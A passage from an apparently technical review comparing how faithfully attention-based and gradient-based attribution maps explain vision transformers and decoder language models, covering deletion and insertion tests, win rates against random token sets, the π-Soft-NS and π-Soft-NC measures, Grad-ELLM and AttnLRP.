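| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.621 | 0.537 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 | 0.583 | 0.568 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 | 0.525 | 0.539 |
| GMAR (L1 version) | 0.445 | 0.444 | 0.531 | 0.531 |

The other three rankings do not depend on the class:

| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.407 | 0.562 |
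| Attention rollout | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Random ranking | 0.512 | 0.505 |

When explaining one class, Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout clearly beat attention on both the deletion and insertion tests. After averaging, gradient-weighted rollout matched attention on deletion while Grad-CAM did much worse, and both scored slightly below attention on insertion. Poolpol and colleagues infer that part of the gradient methods' advantage comes from class information rather than from how they compute the map.

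Grad-CAM's lead over last-layer attention is unlikely to be due to chance. On deletion, the 95% confidence interval was 0.314 to 0.358 for Grad-CAM and 0.390 to 0.425 for last-layer attention. Poolpol and colleagues computed an interval for each class and averaged the bounds, which makes the published intervals too wide. If the three classes' intervals are equally wide, the correct interval for their average is narrower by a factor of √3.

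Class information alone does not make a method perform better, however. HiResCAM, Grad-SAM and GMAR also explained one class, yet none beat last-layer attention on deletion, and averaging hardly changed their deletion scores. How a method uses the gradient therefore matters too.

### Two changes at once

The averaged maps also treat negative contributions differently from the originals. The original methods keep positive contributions and set negative ones to zero, but Poolpol and colleagues used absolute gradients for the averaged versions so that both would count when they combined the classes. Taking absolute values also removes the distinction between evidence for and against a class.

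An example shows why this matters. Suppose the model predicts "malignant", and the products of attention and gradient for three patches are:

| | Malignant | Benign | No lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Patch 2 | −5 | 3 | 2 |
| Patch 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

These products give four possible maps:

| Map | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive part, "malignant" only | 4 | 0 | 1 |
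| Absolute value, "malignant" only | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Positive part, averaged over classes | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Absolute value, averaged over classes | 2.7 | 3.3 | 0.7 |

Patch 2 counts against "malignant", so a deletion test for that class should remove it last. Discarding the signs alone puts it first, and so does averaging alone. The experiment compared only the first and last kinds of map, so it cannot show how much each change contributed to the loss. Testing the two kinds in between would separate the effects.

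Discarding signs might be especially harmful to Grad-CAM, which adds up many feature maps with positive and negative weights. Suppose two feature maps have the values (3, 1) and (4, 0) at two positions, and their weights are 1 and −1. Grad-CAM gives (0, 1), but with absolute weights it would give (7, 1) and highlight the first position instead of the second. This could help explain why averaged Grad-CAM scored close to random on deletion. However, HiResCAM also adds up feature maps with signed gradients, and its score hardly moved, so this is not a full explanation.

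The comparison between rollout and gradient-weighted rollout is cleaner, since both multiply attention through the layers. Their deletion scores were 0.413 and 0.409 respectively, once the gradient version was no longer class-specific or signed. The two still differ in how they handle slices. Attention maps cover one slice at a time, so Poolpol and colleagues had to weight them by the second transformer's attention to each slice. The gradient methods don't need this step because they work back from the final prediction.

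If class information explains the lead, the deletion test puts attention maps at a disadvantage because it measures the probability of only one class. A test that measured the change in all three probabilities together would be fairer to maps that do not depend on the class. That would still not be a reason to use attention maps, since a doctor who asks why the model answered "malignant" needs a map for that answer.

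### How the replacement value hides the difference

Poolpol and colleagues also repeated the deletion test with three replacement values in place of attention masking:

| Deletion score | Black | Lowest intensity in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
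| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM was barely better than random, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. "Black" meant ten standard deviations below the average intensity, outside the range of any test scan. A few such patches probably ruined the prediction wherever they were placed. If the model gave the same output for every damaged scan, its average confidence over the three classes would be one third, because the three probabilities add up to one. All the scores in that column are close to one third, so a good ranking could make little difference.

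Attention masking produced the widest gap between random and Grad-CAM, at 0.176. Filling patches with the scan's own lowest intensity produced a gap of 0.153, so even a simple replacement can work if such values are common in the model's training data. The top two methods swapped ranks between columns, but the differences were at most 0.01, well within the confidence intervals. The choice of replacement value therefore affects how well the test separates methods from chance, but the table gives little evidence about which of the top two is better.

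GMAR is missing from this table because the paper gives two deletion scores for its L1 version under attention masking, 0.412 and 0.445. The first has the same value and confidence interval as Grad-SAM's score, so it may be a copying error.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared nine replacement values on an ordinary vision transformer, using 6,000 explanations. Deletion rankings depended too much on the choice of replacement value to be reliable, and insertion rankings were only somewhat more stable.

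Insertion has another weakness. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) found that when patches were removed from the input entirely, random rankings did well on insertion, because vision transformers can often recognise an image from a random selection of patches. The breast scans may show the same effect, since Grad-SAM was far ahead of the random ranking on deletion but only 0.02 ahead on insertion.

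### Other comparisons on vision transformers

Gradient information also helped on photographs. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) measures faithfulness as the difference between two areas under the curve, one from removing the lowest-scored patches first and the other from removing the highest-scored patches first. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.269 and AGCAM, which combines attention with gradients, scored 0.369. The test replaced the removed patches with zeros and did not separate the effect of class information from that of the rest of the method.

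Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different measure in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*. They had found that common removal tests did not reliably distinguish advanced methods from random scores. Their measure divides the pixels into groups by score and replaces one group at a time with the image's average value. For each pair of groups, they add the difference in score if replacing the higher-scored group had the larger effect on confidence, and subtract it otherwise. They then divide the result by the total of the differences. For example, three groups with scores of 5, 3 and 1 and drops in confidence of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 give (2 + 4 − 2) / 8 = 0.5. On this measure, both using gradients and combining several layers made attention-based maps markedly more faithful.

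The best way to use the gradient varies between networks. Mehri and colleagues report that Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method did worse than Grad-CAM on EVA, a large transformer, which reverses the original result on ViT-Base.

The closest comparison to the breast MRI study comes from Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*. They tested Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout on four transformers, using 520 images of blood cells and 117 breast ultrasound images:

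| Images and network | Deletion: Grad-CAM | Deletion: gradient-weighted rollout | Insertion: Grad-CAM | Insertion: gradient-weighted rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, ViT | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Blood cells, DeiT | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Blood cells, DINO | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Blood cells, Swin | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Ultrasound, ViT | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
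| Ultrasound, DeiT | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Ultrasound, DINO | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Ultrasound, Swin | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

In Barekatain and Glocker's table, Grad-CAM did worse on deletion with ViT and Swin on both sets of images, although they write that it did better on every network. The Swin results are also hard to interpret, because rollout needs every patch to keep its place from layer to layer, and Swin merges patches. *HiLRP* (2026), a benchmark of ten image classifiers, treats rollout and attention-gradient methods as undefined for such networks.

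Grad-CAM did best with DINO, a transformer that learned from unlabelled images before Barekatain and Glocker fine-tuned it. The breast MRI classifier used a later model from the same family, so Grad-CAM's good result there may depend partly on this kind of training. Poolpol and colleagues describe their two leading methods as consistent with the earlier study. But Barekatain and Glocker tested only those two methods, without comparing them to plain attention or a random ranking, so their results cannot show that the two are the strongest.

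## Attention and gradients in large language models

Gradient-based scores have mostly beaten attention weights on text classifiers, but Basu and Chakraborty found the opposite in language models such as Llama and Mistral. These models generate text one token at a time, so to use one as a classifier, researchers put the text into a prompt that asks for a label, then read off the probability of each label as the next word.

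Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on film-review sentences (SST-2), whole film reviews (IMDB), sentence pairs (e-SNLI) and news topics (AG News), with 500 texts per dataset. They compared one gradient score with attention weights averaged over all layers and heads. They left out integrated gradients because it would have needed too much memory on the larger models.

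### Counting wins against random sets

For each text, the test keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and removes the rest. It then measures how much of the prediction survives:

retention = (p(kept tokens) − p(empty)) / (p(full text) − p(empty))

Here p is the probability of the model's label, and "empty" means the prompt with no text in it. If the probability is 0.50 for the empty prompt, 0.78 for the full text and 0.72 for the kept tokens, retention is 0.22/0.28 = 0.79. The test also computes retention for 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets with lower retention than the kept tokens, so a random ranking should have a win rate of about 50%.

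Basu and Chakraborty call the basic version "deletion" because it deletes the other 80% of the tokens. It is really a sufficiency test. These are the win rates in percent:

| | SST-2: attention | SST-2: gradient | IMDB: attention | IMDB: gradient | e-SNLI: attention | e-SNLI: gradient | AG News: attention | AG News: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 | 56.0 | 44.0 | 42.6 | 64.0 | 29.5 | 70.8 | 48.7 |
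| LFM2 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 50.3 | 54.0 | 66.6 | 45.3 | 57.0 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 | 42.4 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 86.4 | 83.7 | 56.0 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 | 46.0 | 52.5 | 47.4 | 85.2 | 97.2 | 47.5 | 42.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 | 55.4 | 94.9 | 91.4 | 77.3 | 53.9 | 62.2 | 55.1 |
| Mistral | 57.5 | 47.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 | 71.1 | 50.7 | 51.7 | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 | 40.5 | 84.6 | 70.2 | 63.7 | 55.2 | 49.4 | 39.1 |
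| Average | 57.2 | 47.1 | 68.8 | 64.7 | 73.5 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 48.5 |

Attention has the higher win rate in 25 of the 28 pairs. The exceptions are LFM2 on IMDB, Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI and Mistral on AG News. Attention's average lead is 14 points on e-SNLI but only 4 on IMDB.

### Worse than random

Of the 56 win rates, 18 are below 50%, and 14 of those are for the gradient. Six of the 18 are within three points of 50%, so they could easily be due to chance. A random ranking's win rate on a single text is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, which gives a standard deviation of about 29 points, or 1.3 points for an average over 500 texts. Ten of the other 12 win rates below 50% are for the gradient.

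A ranking can do worse than random if it consistently picks uninformative words. Suppose two of the ten words in a review carry the sentiment, and a map always picks two of the other eight. A random pair includes at least one of the sentiment words 38% of the time, and in those cases it usually beats the map. If the map wins half of the remaining comparisons, its win rate is 31%.

Basu and Chakraborty found that the gradient maps often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. With Llama 3.1, the gradient method scored "a" highest in texts with the phrases "gorgeous, witty, seductive" and "tender, heartfelt drama", and its win rate on those texts was 0%. Basu and Chakraborty do not explain why, but one possibility is that each token in these models can attend only to earlier ones, so a small change to the first word can affect every later position. The gradient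 would then correctly show that the output is sensitive to the first word, even though that word alone does not indicate the sentiment.

Attention maps can also do worse than random. The lowest win rates under deletion came from GPT-2 on French film reviews, with 15.8% for attention and 14.8% for the gradient. However, in the paper's separate check of how the number of tokens kept affects results, the same model and language scored 49.0% and 49.6%, also at 20% of the tokens. Something else must have differed between the two runs, so the low figures need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

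The result also depends on the prompt. Basu and Chakraborty tried 14 prompts with GPT-2 across the four English tasks, and attention led with 11 of them. On e-SNLI, attention led by 49 points with the standard prompt and 72 with another, but the gradient led by 3 points with a third. GPT-2 chose the right one of three labels 31% to 34% of the time on that task, which is no better than guessing, so these large gaps may not generalize to models that can do the task.

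### Filling the gaps with other text

In a second version of the test, Basu and Chakraborty replaced the removed tokens with tokens from other texts in the dataset, excluding a list of words that reveal the label. This keeps the text the same length, but the replacements may still introduce new evidence about the label. For example, the list for AG News contained no topic words, though Basu and Chakraborty estimate that fewer than 0.2% of replacements would have been topic words.

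| Attention win rate, average over seven models | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest deleted | 57.2% | 68.8% | 73.5% | 56.4% |
| Rest filled in | 53.1% | 74.5% | 65.8% | 54.3% |

The averages changed only moderately, but some individual results changed much more. On e-SNLI with Llama 3.2, attention dropped from 86.4% to 42.6%, while the gradient stayed almost the same (83.7% and 83.4%). Attention therefore went from slightly ahead of the gradient to 41 points behind it. With Llama 3.1, the gradient led on e-SNLI in both versions, and with filled-in text it scored 90.1% against attention's 74.0%.

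Basu and Chakraborty report that with filled-in text, attention still beat the gradient on SST-2 and the two were close on IMDB. Attention's advantage on short reviews therefore doesn't depend on deletion, though its advantage on sentence pairs sometimes does.

Replacing tokens with a special token would have been a poor alternative to deleting them. When Basu and Chakraborty used an unknown-word token as the replacement in GPT-2, win rates on 100 SST-2 sentences were 12.9% for attention and 22.0% for the gradient. With deletion, they were 59.8% and 52.8% on the same number of sentences. Replacement put the gradient ahead of attention, but it also made the model's outputs degenerate, so the new ranking is not informative.

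### Could the choice of gradient score explain the result?

The paper does not report how each token's gradient was reduced to a single score. A poor choice could make the gradient look less faithful than it is. On BERT, the length of the gradient identified planted words far more reliably than the signed scores did.

This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A score with an arbitrary sign could hardly win 97.2% of comparisons, as the gradient did with Llama 3.1 on e-SNLI. Layer normalisation also does not exactly cancel the dot product in models such as GPT-2 and Llama.

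In Basu and Chakraborty's own results for BERT, the gradient kept more of the prediction than attention did on three of five datasets, and attention was ahead by only 0.004 on SST-2. If they computed the gradient score the same way for BERT and the language models, the type of model must account for part of the reversal.

But the BERT comparison is weak evidence. On IMDB, the paper found that the gradient was significantly better than random sets for 57% of texts and attention for 33%, but on the other datasets neither method was significantly better for any text. The significance test is also insensitive. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. The paper's correction for testing 500 texts at once requires the k-th smallest p-value to be at most 0.1 × k/500, so at least 50 texts must reach the minimum before any counts as significant. The zeros on the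 other datasets therefore do not mean that the maps never did better than random sets.

### Why soft removal favours high average scores

Huang and Chan (2026) compared more methods on two of the same model families in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They tested attention, vanilla gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They started from Soft-NS and Soft-NC, versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024.

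These measures treat each attribution score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as a probability. Soft-NS keeps each token's vector with a probability equal to its score and otherwise replaces the vector with zeros. Soft-NC does the reverse and removes each token with a probability equal to its score. Both then measure how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the two distributions have nothing in common. If D is this distance and D₀ is the distance when every vector is zero, then

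Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀, with the high-scored tokens mostly kept

Soft-NC = D / D₀, with the high-scored tokens mostly removed

Higher is better for both. The problem, as Huang and Chan point out, is that a map with higher scores overall keeps more tokens in the first test and removes more in the second. It can therefore do better at both without ranking the tokens any better. The following two maps rank four words in the same order:

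| | Map A | Map B | Map A, square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| gorgeous | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| seductive | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| movie | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| a | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For Soft-NS, map A keeps 1.4 words on average and map B keeps 2, so map B will usually score better.

On IMDB reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, while attention and the three gradient methods kept between 17 and 21. The random scores also had a better Soft-NS (0.132) than attention (0.052) and the gradient methods (0.086 to 0.089).

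Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score in a map to the same power α, chosen so that the new scores average a fixed target π. In the example, a target of 0.50 requires α = 0.5 for map A, and this power turns map A into map B. They repeat the measurement for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve. They call the new measures π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC.

The correction equalises the average score but not the shape of the distribution, so two maps with the same ranking can still get different results. A score of zero also stays zero at any positive power, so if half the scores in a map are zero, the average cannot exceed 0.5, whatever the target.

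### Grad-ELLM and the corrected rankings

Huang and Chan also propose a method of their own, Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with gradients. For each layer, it computes

score of token i = max(0, λᵢ × (w · vᵢ))

Here vᵢ is the token's value vector, w is the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to the attention layer's output, and λᵢ is a weight based on attention. The product w · vᵢ accounts for the token's effect on the logit, which an attention weight alone does not measure. Grad-ELLM then sums the scores over several layers.

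It sets λᵢ using the raw attention scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, instead of the softmax weights. Raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, whereas softmax would turn them into 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The resulting maps spread scores over more words.

The table shows averages over five datasets. Three are classification datasets: IMDB, SST-2 and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). In the other two, the model answers "why" questions about stories (TellMeWhy) or continues biographies (WikiBio). Huang and Chan also tested a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama.

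| | π-Soft-NS: Llama 8B | π-Soft-NS: Mistral | π-Soft-NS: Llama 70B | π-Soft-NC: Llama 8B | π-Soft-NC: Mistral | π-Soft-NC: Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.510 | 0.779 | 0.499 | 0.377 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.619 | 0.768 | 0.507 | 0.416 |
| Vanilla gradients | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.603 | 0.878 | 0.490 | 0.385 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.595 | 0.878 | 0.493 | 0.372 |
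| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.601 | 0.864 | 0.499 | 0.366 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.919 | 0.520 | 0.420 |

On π-Soft-NS, every method now clearly beats random scores on all three models, as it should. The methods are close together, with the gradient methods slightly ahead of attention on Llama 8B and attention ahead on Llama 70B.

Grad-ELLM has the best average π-Soft-NC on all three models, but there are reasons to discount this. On Mistral and Llama 70B, random scores match or beat some gradient methods, so the measure does not separate good maps from noise well. On Llama 8B, the average depends heavily on BoolQ, where values range from about 1.6 to 2.4, compared with less than 0.9 on the other datasets. Without BoolQ, attention has a higher average than Grad-ELLM (0.567 versus 0.550). A value above 1 also means that removing some tokens changed the output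 more than removing all of them, which is hard to interpret as a measure of lost evidence.

Grad-ELLM also had the advantage of being tuned. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan chose the number of layers that scored best on the same kind of measure they then used to compare the methods. They do not report tuning the other methods, which ran mostly with default settings.

The results also differed between tasks, which the averages don't show. On Llama 8B, attention had a better π-Soft-NS than all three gradient methods on both sets of film reviews, and a worse one on the other three datasets. On Mistral, attention was ahead on all three classification tasks and behind on both generation tasks. The split was less clear on the larger Llama, where attention was ahead of the gradient methods on biographies but behind integrated gradients on film reviews.

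In another version of the test, Huang and Chan kept the attention weights from the original text when they removed tokens, so the model could not shift its attention to the remaining tokens. Vanilla gradients and gradient times input again had slightly better average π-Soft-NS scores than attention on both smaller models. With Llama 8B, Grad-ELLM no longer led on π-Soft-NC, and its average was below those of attention and all three gradient methods.

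### Hard removal gives the same order on film reviews

Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests, which are easier to compare with the results of Basu and Chakraborty. They removed or restored 5% of the tokens at a time and recorded how often the predicted label differed from the original. This reverses the usual directions, so higher is better for deletion and lower is better for insertion. These are the results for Llama 8B:

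| | Deletion: IMDB | Deletion: SST-2 | Deletion: BoolQ | Insertion: IMDB | Insertion: SST-2 | Insertion: BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.177 | 0.287 | 0.229 | 0.172 | 0.258 | 0.209 |
| Attention | 0.257 | 0.331 | 0.239 | 0.085 | 0.182 | 0.189 |
| Vanilla gradients | 0.168 | 0.274 | 0.296 | 0.136 | 0.222 | 0.100 |
| Gradient times input | 0.193 | 0.306 | 0.296 | 0.129 | 0.202 | 0.101 |
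| Integrated gradients | 0.169 | 0.282 | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.217 | 0.114 |

Attention beat all three gradient methods on both tests for both sets of film reviews, but lost to all three on BoolQ. The results for Mistral followed the same pattern. Two groups of researchers, using different tests and different ways of computing the attention map, have therefore found that attention does better on film reviews in language models.

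This makes it less likely that an unusual gradient score caused Basu and Chakraborty's result. Huang and Chan's scores had to lie between 0 and 1, and their results for vanilla gradients and gradient times input were nearly identical on most datasets. Atanasova and colleagues also found this similarity when they used the lengths of both vectors, but not when they kept the signs. Huang and Chan probably used lengths too, and attention still outperformed the gradient methods on film reviews.

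The results that put gradients below random are less certain. Insertion more closely resembles Basu and Chakraborty's test, because both keep the top-ranked tokens, and all three gradient methods clearly beat random scores on insertion. But in Basu and Chakraborty's test on SST-2, the gradient had win rates of only 46.0% with Llama 3.1 and 47.4% with Mistral. They used the base Llama 3.1 rather than the instruction-trained one, and may have used a different gradient score.

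The number of tokens kept could also explain the discrepancy. Huang and Chan found that in their soft tests, attribution maps beat random scores only when the target π was above about 0.5. They could not tell whether the models need more context to do the task at all or whether the maps rank the wrong tokens highest. Either way, a test that keeps only 20% of the tokens may not show how well a map ranks tokens.

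It is also unclear why attention does well on film reviews and badly on BoolQ. A few words often decide the sentiment of a review, and the model may attend to them directly when it chooses the label. To answer a BoolQ question, the model has to relate the question to a passage. It may do much of this before the last layer, but Huang and Chan used the last layer's attention weights. However, e-SNLI also requires the model to relate two pieces of text, and attention did best there for six of seven models under deletion. Basu and Chakraborty averaged attention over all layers, which might explain the difference.

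### AttnLRP: changing the backward rules

Grad-ELLM adds gradients to attention. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, instead changes how scores pass backwards through the whole transformer. It is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that tries to keep the total score the same from layer to layer. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes this kind of method as gradient times input with a modified gradient:

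score = x × modified gradient

The modifications apply to the non-linear steps, attention and normalisation. For example, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) states that an activation function g passes its score back unchanged. In the gradient calculation, this replaces the slope g′(z) with the ratio g(z)/z. Where g has levelled off, the slope is near zero but the ratio may not be, so saturation no longer forces the score towards zero.

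Attention needs a different rule to avoid counting the product of attention weights and value vectors twice. Ali and colleagues' solution, holding the weights constant, gives the whole score to the value vectors. AttnLRP gives half to each. If a token contributes −0.7 to the logit, its value vector gets −0.35 and its attention weight gets −0.35. The second half then passes back through the softmax to the raw attention scores, and from there to the vectors that produced them:

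score of zᵢ = zᵢ × (score of αᵢ − αᵢ × sum of the scores of all α)

Here zᵢ is the raw attention score and αᵢ is the resulting weight. This softmax rule is the same as gradient times input, because the derivative of αᵢ with respect to zᵢ is αᵢ(1 − αᵢ) and that of any other weight αⱼ is −αᵢαⱼ. AttnLRP therefore differs from Ali and colleagues' method mainly because it traces how each word affected the attention weights.

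Whether this makes the maps more faithful depends on the test. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that AttnLRP does better than the constant-weights method on insertion and deletion. In the paper's own experiments, with BERT on SST and IMDB, the constant-weights method agreed better than AttnLRP with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a single token is missing.

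You and colleagues also prove that AttnLRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Take f = x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. A network can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two first:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Halving, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Gradient times input, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
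| Drop when zero replaces one input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

The halving rule keeps the sum of the scores equal to the output, but the scores depend on the order of multiplication. Gradient times input does not depend on the order and matches the effect of removing each input alone, but its scores add up to three times the output. You et al. found the same dependence on order in small attention networks without softmax, trained on handwritten digits, where the order of multiplication is also free.

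This flaw may matter less for a standard transformer, because the softmax between the two multiplications fixes their order. Leave-one-out is also an imperfect measure, since it misses evidence that two words both carry.

You et al. then switched between the two rules layer by layer. Holding the attention weights constant helped most in the middle and late layers, several of which had flatter attention. In early layers, AttnLRP's rule could work better. The researchers suspect the softmax step is the cause, because its derivative describes only small changes, while removing a word can change the attention weights greatly.
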